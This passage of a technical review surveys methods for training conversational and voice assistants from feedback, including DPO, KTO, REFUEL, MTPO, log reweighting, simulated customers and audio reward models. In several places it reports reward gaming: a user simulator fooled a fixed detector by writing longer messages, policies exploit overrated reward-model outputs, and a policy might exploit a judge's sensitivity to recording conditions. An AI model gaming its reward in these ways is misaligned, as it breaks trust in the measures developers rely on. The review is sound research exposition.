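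$$L_{\varepsilon}(m)=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, so the ideal margin is:

$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If 20% of the pairs are reversed, the ideal margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At that margin, the policy gives the preferred response an 80% probability of being better, which matches the share of correct labels. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 1.01, about twice the 0.50 at the ideal margin.

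If the log contained one pair hundreds of times, with a fifth of the copies reversed, training with the plain loss would lead to the same margin. But most conversations occur only once, and a large model can memorise each one, including the reversed ones.

Another correction estimates the loss that clean labels would have given:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$$

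This corrected loss is exactly right when averaged over many labels, but on a single pair it falls without limit as the margin grows, so it doesn't stop a large model from memorising mistakes. Both corrections also use one error rate for all pairs. If 5% of music pairs and 35% of booking pairs are reversed, using an average of 20% makes the assistant too cautious about music and too confident about bookings.

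### Single responses marked good or bad

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns directly from single labels such as a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the method, each response has the loss:

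$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is roughly how far the policy has moved from the reference policy overall. According to *SLIME* (2026), engineers estimate it by pairing requests with responses to other requests in the same batch.

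Suppose training has doubled the probability of a response, so $\rho$ is 0.69, and $z_0$ is 0.1. With $\beta$ and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.36 if the customer liked the response and 0.64 if they complained. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between good and bad responses. With 1,000 good responses and 9,000 bad ones, engineers could give each good one nine times the weight of a bad one.

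KTO also differs from DPO when a label strongly contradicts the policy. DPO gives almost full weight to a pair that the policy ranks very wrongly, but KTO's loss is flat far from the reference point, so such a label hardly changes the policy. This is useful when the label is an accident, such as a polite "thanks" after a wrong booking, but it also means that the policy learns little from a genuine complaint about a mistake the assistant makes confidently.

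Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and used them to train text models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with KTO. KTO matched or beat DPO, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. They concluded that no single loss is best in every setting. But their data consisted of deliberate judgements, not guesses about what a customer's silence meant.

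### Why old conversations are not enough

Engineers can apply any of these methods to a conversation by treating everything before a response as its context. But the old assistant's responses shaped that context. In the log, the old assistant searches near the wrong place and the customer says "No, the Lyric theatre". If the new assistant asked "Do you mean the Lyric theatre?" instead, the customer would probably say "yes", and the rest of the logged conversation would never happen. An assistant trained on the log practises recovering from the old assistant's mistakes, but not handling the conversations that its own questions lead to.

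Judging one turn at a time is also unreliable. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) compares a chatbot that answers directly with one that asks for more details. A reviewer who sees only those two responses can't tell which is better, because that depends on how the customer replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, measured how much these problems matter. They trained five versions of the text model Llama 3 8B in conversations with a larger Llama model that played the user. GPT-4 then compared each version with the original model in 500 conversations of five exchanges. The table shows how often each version won. All five use the same kind of loss but differ in the source of their training conversations and in which responses they learned from.

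| Training data | First exchange | Fifth exchange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conversations with their existing last responses | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Existing conversations with new last responses | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Existing conversations, continued from a random point | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| New conversations, learning only from the last response | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
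| New conversations, learning from any response | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training only on existing conversations left the model slightly worse than before, winning just under 50% of comparisons with the original. It did worst in the fifth exchange, when the conversation depended heavily on its own earlier replies. The margin of error for each exchange is about 4 points, so the small gaps may be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear.

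### Estimating what a response leads to

The last row of the table is a method called REFUEL. It trains the policy in five steps:

1. Run a conversation between the current policy and a simulated user, and stop at a random turn.
2. Have the policy write two different responses at that point.
3. Continue both conversations to the end.
4. Score both whole conversations with a reward model.
5. Adjust the policy so that its preference between the two responses matches the difference in score.

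The difference between the final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much more future reward one response brings than the other. If $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses and $R$ and $R'$ are the final scores, training minimises:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy before this round, and $\eta$ sets how far one round can move it. Suppose the conversation that begins with the question about the Lyric ends with a score of 0.9, and the one that begins with a search ends with 0.4. With $\eta=1$, the training target multiplies the odds of asking rather than searching by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. DPO would use only the order of the two scores, not the size of the gap.

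Gao and colleagues report that, after training with REFUEL, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations. It led only in the fourth and fifth exchanges, by 4.2 and 3.2 points, and the larger model was ahead on average, with 61.2% against 56.6%.

In another test, the questions came from existing dialogues and did not change with the model's answers. REFUEL again beat the alternatives, winning 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset, against 80.2% for the next best method. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on the simulated user, although an AI judge still decided the results.

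REFUEL can only learn about responses that the current policy sometimes gives. If the assistant never asks which Lyric the customer means, no pair will contain that question. The paper's guarantee likewise covers only policies whose conversations and responses already appear in training.

### Comparing whole conversations

MTPO, the method from Lang and colleagues, uses a preference model instead of a score for each conversation. The model takes two complete conversations that began in the same way and estimates the probability that the first is better. Comparing pairs allows for preferences that no single score can represent. For example, customers might prefer a quick booking to a careful one, a careful one to a chatty one, and a chatty one to a quick one.

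With such preferences there may be no policy with the highest score, so MTPO looks for one that does at least as well as any rival in a direct comparison (a Nash equilibrium). The policy competes against itself. At each round $t$, it has pairs of conversations with a simulated partner, and the update is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(x,y)}$$

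$Q(x,y)$ is the probability that a conversation containing response $y$ will be the preferred one, minus the penalties still to come. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference policy. If the conversation is preferred 60% of the time when the assistant asks about the Lyric and 40% of the time when it searches, then with $\eta=1$ and ignoring that pull, each round multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

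Lang and colleagues proved that this process converges, assuming exact values of $Q$ for every possible conversation. A language model can't provide those, so the version they tested estimates them with a second network. In the test, the teacher they trained held a text conversation with a simulated student that had a preferred way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, labelled the preferences and judged the results.

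With 3-billion-parameter models, a variant of MTPO beat a model trained on turn-by-turn judgements in at least 93% of comparisons. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for whole conversations in 86% of comparisons. The second result is more informative about MTPO itself, because both methods learned from complete conversations. Both results measure how well the teacher model learned to match Gemini's preferences, as the paper acknowledges.

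The researchers also trained a simulated car dealer to sell at a high price, a task that can be scored more objectively. When both methods learned from preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and the reward-based method scored 53.2. The reward-based method scored 58.4 when it was trained with the actual sale prices.

A company would have to collect comparisons of whole conversations to use MTPO, and voice logs rarely contain two conversations that start identically. Wang and colleagues' learned turn scores need only one result per conversation, which is closer to what a log provides, but they also trained their policy against simulated users.

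### Estimating a new policy from the old log

Before letting a new policy talk to anyone, engineers can estimate its results by reweighting the old log. Suppose the old policy chose at random whether to ask a clarifying question:

| Choice | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Guessed | 9,000 | 5,400 | 60% |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,100 | 61% |

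A new policy would ask half of the time. Each logged conversation gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of the choice divided by the old policy's:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the choice in conversation $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Conversations with a question get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and those with a guess get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimate is (700 × 5 + 5,400 × 0.56)/10,000, or about 65%. Its margin of error is about 2.4 points, wider than the 1.0 for the old policy's 61%, because the estimate relies heavily on the 1,000 conversations with a question.

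The method works well here because the old policy made both choices often and at random. It breaks down in several situations:

- *The old policy never made the choice.* There are no conversations to reweight.
- *It made the choice very rarely.* If it had asked in only 10 of the 10,000 conversations, each would have a weight of 500, and one extra success would raise the estimate by 5 points.
- *It chose for reasons missing from the log.* If it asked only when the name was ambiguous, the 70% doesn't apply to customers whose requests were already clear.
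- *The conversation contains many choices.* The weights multiply, so a policy that makes four logged choices five times as likely gives that conversation a weight of 625.
- *The new policy behaves differently later on.* The 70% includes whatever the old assistant did after its question.

Capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy's behaviour. Reweighting therefore suits a single decision per request better than a long conversation.

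### Limits on changes to Alexa's routing

Routing is a decision of this kind, in which the assistant chooses an interpretation of each request and a skill (the service that will handle the request). In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022) trained a router on logged requests, weighting each by an estimate of how satisfied the customer was. The researchers, who worked at Amazon Alexa AI, tested the router on real customers of a commercial voice assistant, presumably Alexa.

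The new router learned to send "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to question answering instead of shopping. It also made new mistakes, such as sending "what is the best song in the world" to a music search when question answering would have been better.

To limit such surprises, the system combined two models. One copied the current router's decisions, and the other was optimised for higher reward. Suppose engineers want at least 90% of decisions about timers to stay the same, and the second model matches the current router 80% of the time. The system then sends a random half of the timer requests to the copying model, which raises agreement to about 90%.

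In a live test with about 6 million customers, the team released four new models, one a week. Reweighted estimates correlated at 0.89 with the live results, though their absolute levels differed. The estimates also correctly predicted that the fourth model would do worse than the third. The team released it anyway, because the predicted drop was within its tolerance. Estimates like these seem good enough for ranking small changes to a router, but not for forecasting exact success rates.

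Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, built the limits into training instead. They measured how closely the new router follows the old one as:

$$1-\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\big|$$

By this measure, a policy that asks clarifying questions 50% of the time instead of 10% has a similarity of only 60%. In their most detailed configuration, each domain has its own range:

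| Domain | Required similarity to the current router |
|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% |
| Music | 90–97% |
| Knowledge questions | 80–95% |
| Everything else | 98–100% |

The upper limits for music and knowledge questions force the router to try new options. A wrong song wastes a few seconds of a customer's time, whereas a wrong purchase or an unlocked door is more serious. Training adds a penalty whenever a domain leaves its range, and repeatedly adjusts the penalty based on how well the limits hold on a separate batch of data.

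Kachuee and Lee tested a simpler version live, with a 99% limit for every domain. The new router made the same decision as the current one 99.1% of the time and raised the measured reward by 0.19%. The older two-model system changed more decisions (1.9%) and had no significant effect on reward. The tests ran in different weeks, each with its own control group, so the comparison is indirect.

The average reward rose by 0.19%. Because less than 1% of decisions changed, this amounts to a gain of roughly a fifth of the average reward for each changed decision. The reward was calculated from satisfaction metrics, so the result depends on how well those metrics reflect what customers thought.

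### Simulated customers

REFUEL and MTPO need thousands of new conversations with a policy that is still making mistakes. Companies can't easily ask real customers to put up with those mistakes, so researchers have a language model play the customer. The model receives a goal, such as booking a table for four near the Lyric theatre at six thirty, and talks to the assistant until the task appears to be done.

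Ordinary chatbots are unrealistic when they play customers. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban et al., 2026) compared simulated users with real people's typed conversations from WildChat. In conversations of up to six turns, real people revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, whereas two chatbots playing users revealed 70% to 77%. The chatbots also repeated themselves more. Such a simulated customer would ask for "a table for four near the Lyric theatre on Friday at six thirty", so the assistant would never need to learn to ask which Lyric or what time.

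Customer simulators trained on real people's messages sound more natural but tend to lose track of the customer's goal. If a simulator leaves out that the booking is for Friday, the assistant may lose points for booking the wrong day.

Gul and colleagues built their simulator, UserLM-2.0, from a model trained on real messages. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering the whole goal, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a detector of simulated messages. Within 75 training steps, an early version learned to fool a fixed detector by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps.

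A conversation counted as valid if it passed basic quality checks, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goal, and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| Who played the user | Valid conversations | Typical words per part of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI chatbot | 6.7% | 83 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 14.1% | 120 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real people | 80.2% | 34 |

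UserLM-2.0 is a clear improvement, but more than half of its conversations still fail the test. For goals with seven parts, only 12.6% were valid. The standard for sounding natural is also lenient. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real.

The simulator learned from text chats in which the assistant had no tools. Its training data therefore didn't include problems specific to voice, such as having to wait through a spoken list or a speech recogniser transcribing "Lyric" as "lyrics". A company training a voice assistant would need to add these problems to the simulation, for example by playing synthesised speech through the real recogniser, and then confirm any gains with real customers.

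### Checking the outcome instead of the conversation

A simulated customer's goal is known in advance, so engineers can check whether the assistant achieved it. For the restaurant request, a program can check a test copy of the booking system when the conversation ends. The reward is 1 if a table for four is booked at a restaurant near the theatre on Friday at six thirty, and 0 otherwise. The assistant can't raise this reward by sounding confident or getting a polite "thanks".

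The check has to cover unwanted changes too. Otherwise, an assistant that made the right booking and several unwanted ones would pass. Engineers may also need a small penalty for each turn, like the one in Su and colleagues' Cambridge restaurant system, because a customer who has to answer twelve questions won't be happy even if the booking is right.

With real customers, a program can check that the booking matches what they agreed to, but not whether it meets needs they never mentioned. Many requests also have no outcome to look up. For example, no database entry shows whether an answer about a film was interesting.

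Satisfaction scores from simulated customers are easier to collect. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a text agent for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The agent deals with complaints about late, damaged or missing food and can offer a voucher. Its reward has three parts: the simulated customer's final satisfaction, another model's scores for each turn, and a penalty for giving a voucher. During training, a controller raises the penalty when the agent gives vouchers in more than 30% of conversations and lowers it when the rate falls below that.

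On the harder set of simulated customers, the larger of two agents averaged 3.05 out of 5 for satisfaction and gave vouchers in 27.5% of conversations. An agent trained only to imitate good conversations averaged 2.15 and gave vouchers in 45.0%. In a separate test of the smaller agent, removing the voucher penalty raised the voucher rate from 30.8% to 38.8% without raising satisfaction. However, simulated customers may be easier to satisfy with words than real customers whose food was never delivered.

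The Meituan researchers also tested their agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that the agents had not been trained on. The benchmark scores an agent by checking the final state of a database. The larger agent left the database in the correct state in 49.1% of the retail tasks, up from 45.6% before training, and in 32.0% of the airline tasks, up from 20.0%. There are only 50 airline tasks, so that gain amounts to six more successes. The training seems to have taught the agent more than how to please the simulated customers it trained with, though the gain on retail tasks was small.

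### Matching the method to the data

| Available data | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and a reward model | Sample several responses and imitate the best, or use PPO or GRPO | The policy learns to give responses that the reward model overrates |
| Preference pairs | DPO, with an allowance for reversed pairs | The error rate differs between kinds of request |
| Single responses marked good or bad | KTO | Engineers count silence as a verdict |
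| A log that records the probability of each choice | Reweighting, with limits on how much each domain may change | The old policy rarely or never made the choice that the new one favours |
| A simulator and scores for whole conversations | REFUEL | The simulated customers are too clear and too patient |
| A simulator and comparisons of whole conversations | MTPO | The policy learns the taste of the AI judge |
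| Simulated tasks with known goals | Reinforcement learning with a check on the outcome | The assistant gets the right result in a way that annoys customers |

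## Rewarding timing, interruption and tone in speech

The training methods described so far mostly treat a response as a string of words. A customer also hears when the assistant starts speaking, how long it talks and what its voice sounds like, and a transcript leaves most of this out.

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a person planning a trip to Australia asks a voice chatbot "Can you help me?" The chatbot asks what they are planning to do there, and the person says "Can you help me plan the trip?" The person may have been repeating themselves, because the timestamps show that the chatbot started its question half a second before they had finished speaking. In the text alone, they seem to be making their request more precise.

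A transcript also loses emphasis and hesitation. If the customer stresses "theatre" in "No, the Lyric theatre", the assistant probably picked a bar with the same name. If they stress "Lyric", it probably picked a different theatre. A pause after "a table for" may mean that the customer is still counting guests.

Even a good written answer can be tiresome to listen to. Suppose the assistant finds nine restaurants near the theatre and describes each in 14 words. The list is easy to skim on a screen, but at 150 words a minute it takes 50 seconds to read aloud, and a customer who wants the second restaurant has heard enough after 11 seconds. Describing three restaurants and asking whether to go on would take under 20 seconds.

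### Preference pairs about when to speak

Wu and colleagues tried to teach a full-duplex model better timing and better answers together. The model was Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, and a large number of people talked to it live about whatever they liked. The researchers turned these conversations into preference pairs in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribed what people said, with a time for each word. The researchers then discarded the people's audio for privacy.
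2. Mistral Large 2, a language model, read the transcripts and scored Moshi's responses on seven qualities, including accuracy, safety, tone, talking over the person and failing to answer. A program also searched for timing problems, because language models can't always judge timestamps reliably.
3. The first flagged response in a conversation, and sometimes one later one, became the rejected half of a pair. If the answer was bad, Mistral wrote a better one. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred response began only after the person had finished, and kept the same words if they were good enough. If Moshi had stayed silent, the preferred response was an answer at the right moment.
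4. Speech synthesis recreated the person's side with every word at its original time, and spoke the new responses in Moshi's voice.

This gave 283,740 pairs, of which 154,301 had contexts that did not overlap. In this smaller set, timing was the only problem in 57% of pairs, content was the only problem in 20%, and the rest had both problems. Of the timing-only pairs, 82% concerned silence and 18% concerned interruptions.

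Moshi can learn timing from these pairs because its text output includes the gaps between words. In each 80-millisecond step, it produces eight audio tokens and one text token, which is either a piece of a word or padding. Suppose a customer says "a table for", pauses for 0.8 seconds (ten steps) and adds "four". In the rejected response, Moshi starts a word at the fifth step, while in the preferred one the text token is padding at all ten steps. Raising the probability of the preferred response teaches Moshi to wait.

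The researchers trained Moshi offline with a variant of DPO whose margin depends only on the text tokens:

$$m=\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi(T^+\mid x,A^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T^+\mid x,A^+)}-\frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi(T^-\mid x,A^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T^-\mid x,A^-)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $T$ is the text of a response with its padding, and $A$ is the audio from both sides during that response. Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps long responses from counting for more. When the researchers also trained on the probabilities of Moshi's audio tokens, its accuracy on spoken questions fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

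### A model that talks too much

The mix of pairs greatly affected how much Moshi talked. In this table, accuracy is the average over three sets of spoken questions, and safety is the average over two tests of how the model handles unsafe requests. The last column shows how many words Moshi produced before reaching 20 padding tokens, a rough measure of how long it talks.

| Training pairs | Number | Accuracy | Safety | Words |
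|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silence only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silence | 88,400 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the pairs about silence. They may have raised both scores for the same reason, since a model that says nothing can neither answer a question nor refuse a dangerous request. They also made Moshi talk more than four times as long. Wu and colleagues write that the pairs about interruptions moderate this increase, but adding them shortened replies by only 1.5 words.

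For the final mix, the researchers kept roughly 9,000 of the 72,000 pairs about silence. Moshi still talked for roughly two and a half times as long as before training. When people later tried Moshi, the researchers doubled a setting that controls padding, apparently to make it pause more.

The extra words seem to have been mostly unnecessary. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 2, which ties the model more closely to the reference policy, cut replies from 51.4 words to 34.5 and lowered accuracy by only one point. For a voice assistant, the shorter replies would probably be worth that small loss in accuracy.

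The imbalance came from the log, in which Moshi's most common timing fault was failing to answer. Most of the timing pairs therefore trained it to speak. If an assistant's log were full of customers interrupting long lists, pairs built in the same way would make it more likely to stop too soon.

The preferred tone came from the instructions to Mistral, not from the people who talked to Moshi. Mistral was told to write replies that were "very informal, a bit funny and cheerful". That tone may suit a chatbot better than an assistant explaining that it has made a booking error.

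The same pairs worked less well on a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. Its safety score rose by 11 points, but its accuracy rose by only one point, and its replies grew from 19 words to 91. A company that offers several voices would have to test each of them.

### Rating whole conversations from transcripts

To test Moshi in longer conversations, the researchers asked fluent English speakers to talk to the original and trained versions, in conversations lasting from 30 seconds to just over two minutes. The speakers received broad topics, some of them unsafe, and decided what to say. They recorded four hours of conversation with each version. Other people then rated 99 conversations per version from 0 to 4 for coherence, engagement and helpfulness.

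In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher on engagement, coherence and helpfulness. At 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but with trade-offs in the other two. Wu and colleagues point out that their preference pairs mostly correct the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had less training on later replies.

The raters read only transcripts, so they could notice that Moshi had failed to answer, but not that its voice was flat or that a reply was tedious to listen to. The study also does not report how often the trained Moshi, the version in the conversation about Australia, interrupted people or how long it kept them waiting. It therefore shows that timing pairs change how much a model talks, but gives much weaker evidence that they improve its timing.

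### Scoring words and timing separately

A reward model that listens to both sides of a conversation could measure timing more directly. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, built one that checks content and timing separately. It looks for two kinds of content error: replies that don't fit the context, and forgetting what the conversation was about after an interruption. It also looks for four timing errors:

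- The assistant mistakes a pause for the end of the customer's turn and starts talking.
- It stops talking when the customer only says "uh-huh".
- It leaves a long silence before answering.
- It keeps talking when the customer is clearly trying to interrupt.

The model writes one analysis of the content and one of the timing, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. None of its categories covers an answer that is too long. If the assistant read out nine restaurants but stopped promptly when the customer said "the second one", the response could pass both checks.

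Combining the checks into one score also discards information. Suppose an assistant in training produces four responses that all start too late, and only one names the right theatre. All four score 0. Because GRPO relies on differences between scores within the group, the four responses provide no training signal. The researchers acknowledge that their score may be too sparse for some training and suggest rewarding content and timing separately.

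They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, on about 6,400 synthetic conversations and 389 real ones. On new synthetic conversations from the same source, its verdict was right 98.5% of the time. On 44 recordings of people talking to commercial voice models, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o, a difference of only four recordings. When trained without the real conversations, it scored 97.5% on synthetic speech but only 56.8% on the recordings. A company that tested such a model only on synthetic speech could badly overestimate its accuracy on real conversations.

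General audio models sometimes miss obvious timing mistakes. In one example, an assistant cut in before a person had finished speaking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the change of speaker as immediate and natural, and GPT-4o found no notable interruptions.

Chen and colleagues have not yet used their reward model to train an assistant. They contrast it with ORISE, an earlier system that trains on its own conversations and rewards good timing with simple rules. The rules rely on software that detects when someone is speaking, so they can penalise a late reply but can't measure whether it made sense.

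### Rewards for the voice itself

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) rewarded responses for their meaning, sound quality, intelligibility and emotional fit. They took contexts from Switchboard, about 300 hours of recorded phone calls between people, and had a speech model generate ten candidate responses at each turn. They then used automatic measures to choose 165,700 preference pairs.

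For the last three qualities, both responses in a pair had the same words, so the model could not raise its score for sound quality by changing what it said. The table shows the results for a version that takes turns with the other speaker.

| Quality | How the study measured it | Before | Trained on this quality alone | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Score out of 10 from an AI judge | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
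| Sound quality | UTMOS, software that predicts listeners' ratings | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Intelligibility | Words a recogniser gets wrong | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Emotion | Average rank among the systems compared (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Training on each quality alone improved that quality, but training on all four together made emotion worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the judge of meaning gave higher scores to safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. The clearest gain in meaning was among the lowest scores. Training on meaning alone reduced the share of responses scoring below 5 from 10.2% to 7.1%.

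The gain in sound quality is harder to interpret because UTMOS was used both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the result. A listening test would have shown whether people also heard an improvement.

#### Applying one preference to many blocks of speech

The researchers also trained a duplex model, which alternates between hearing a short block of the other speaker's audio and producing a block of its own. It has to commit to the start of a sentence before anyone can judge the whole. A preference between complete responses can still train it, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks:

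$$\log\pi(Y\mid h)=\sum_b\log\pi(Y_b\mid h_b)$$

Here $Y_b$ is one block of the response $Y$, $h$ is the conversation before the response, and $h_b$ is $h$ plus everything both sides have said up to that block. The total goes into the standard DPO loss, so the individual blocks don't need labels.

A preference between two responses doesn't identify the block that caused the problem. Suppose the preferred response offers three restaurants and the rejected one reads out nine. Training discourages every block that appears only in the longer list, although the first few may have been fine. Blockwise training therefore has the same credit-assignment problem as training on a rating for a whole conversation.

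After training, the duplex model's score from an AI judge rose from 5.95 to 6.00. Its responses also matched what people had said in the original calls more closely. The study used no reward for timing and reports no timing or sound results for this model, so it gives little evidence about whether the model became easier to talk to.

### Why WavAlign trains words and sound differently

Training directly on sound can also make a voice much worse. Many of the researchers behind the dual-axis model showed this in a separate paper, *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026). They applied DPO to all the text and speech tokens of VITA-Audio, a model that produces both in one sequence. Its average score for expressive speech fell from 2.55 to 1.22 out of 5. When they applied DPO only to the text tokens, the score was 2.56.

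They identify three reasons for the damage:

- *AI judges are less reliable about sound.* People and several AI models rated eight spoken answers to each of 40 prompts. For VITA-Audio's answers, the rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.50 with people's rankings on meaning, but only 0.15 on sound.
- *The answers differed less in sound.* People's ratings of the eight answers varied almost three times as much for meaning as for sound, so there was rarely a much better voice to learn from.
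- *One score has to cover a large number of speech tokens.* In Moshi, for example, ten seconds of speech contain 1,000 audio tokens but only about 25 words. Most of those tokens have little to do with why one answer was better, and the many small, nearly random changes to them can add up to an unnatural voice.

The results from Arora and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. Both answers in each of their pairs about sound had the same words, so the label could only reflect the voice. WavAlign built its DPO pairs from an equal mix of scores for meaning and sound. Since the answers varied more in meaning, the label probably reflected the words most of the time, and training rewarded or penalized the speech tokens for those words.

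WavAlign's solution is to use rewards only for the words and to teach the sound by imitation. Its loss combines the two:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{imitate}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The first part trains the model to reproduce good example responses, including their speech. The second applies GRPO to the text tokens. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training and never exceeds 0.8, so imitation always has some influence. It is high only when at least one of the sampled responses is good and the scores differ widely:

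$$\lambda=0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}$$

Here $R$ is the sampled responses' scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises once the best score passes 3. With scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1, $\lambda$ can come close to 0.8. With scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, it is at most 0.05, and the model learns almost entirely by imitation. The software also averages $\lambda$ over recent steps to avoid sudden changes.

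This raised VITA-Audio's expressiveness from 2.55 to 2.91 and its average score on knowledge and reasoning tests from 55.0 to 57.6. A second model, Kimi-Audio, improved by similar amounts. Applying the same method to all tokens instead of only the text gave an expressiveness score of 2.50, so restricting it to text seems to matter a great deal.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the rewards and graded expressiveness, so the expressiveness scores are weak evidence on their own. In a blind listening test, which is more convincing, people judged the trained model's speech more natural in 66% of comparisons and the original model's in 20%, with the rest tied.

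When the reward applies only to text tokens, customer feedback can change the assistant's words but can't directly change its voice. If customers complain that it sounds bored, engineers would need to record or synthesise better examples for it to imitate.

### How well AI judges hear

Better judges of sound might make direct rewards for the voice practical. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained a reward model on about 11,600 pairs of spoken dialogues. No listener had to choose between them, because the labels followed from how the researchers made each pair:

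- In about 9,400 pairs, the preferred version was a recording of people talking, taken from YouTube, acted dialogues or studio recordings. The rejected version had the same words in synthetic speech.
- In the other 2,250, both versions were synthetic. One read out formal, written-style sentences, and the preferred one used fillers, fragments and other features of everyday speech.

The researchers then tested their model and several general audio models on separate pairs of both kinds. Guessing would give 50%.

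| Judge | Human or synthetic voice | Spoken or written style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| SDiaReward (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 97.2% |

The general models were very good at recognising spoken style, which they can do from the words alone. When only the voice differed, GPT-4o Audio did no better than chance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Engineers should still test any audio judge on pairs of recordings with identical words before relying on it to judge a voice.

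SDiaReward's score may overstate how well it represents listeners. It matches the labels 96.6% of the time, but people who judged a random sample of 20 pairs agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time. The model has probably learned to recognise human recordings even when people don't prefer them. It also distinguished human speech from the output of three unfamiliar speech synthesisers with 91% to 98% accuracy, but that too is a test of recognising human recordings.

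An assistant's voice is always synthetic, so engineers need a judge that can rank synthetic voices against each other. SDiaReward also trims audio to 30 seconds, which could cut off the last 20 seconds of the restaurant list. Lu and colleagues have not yet trained an assistant with it, and they warn that a policy could exploit SDiaReward's sensitivity to recording conditions.

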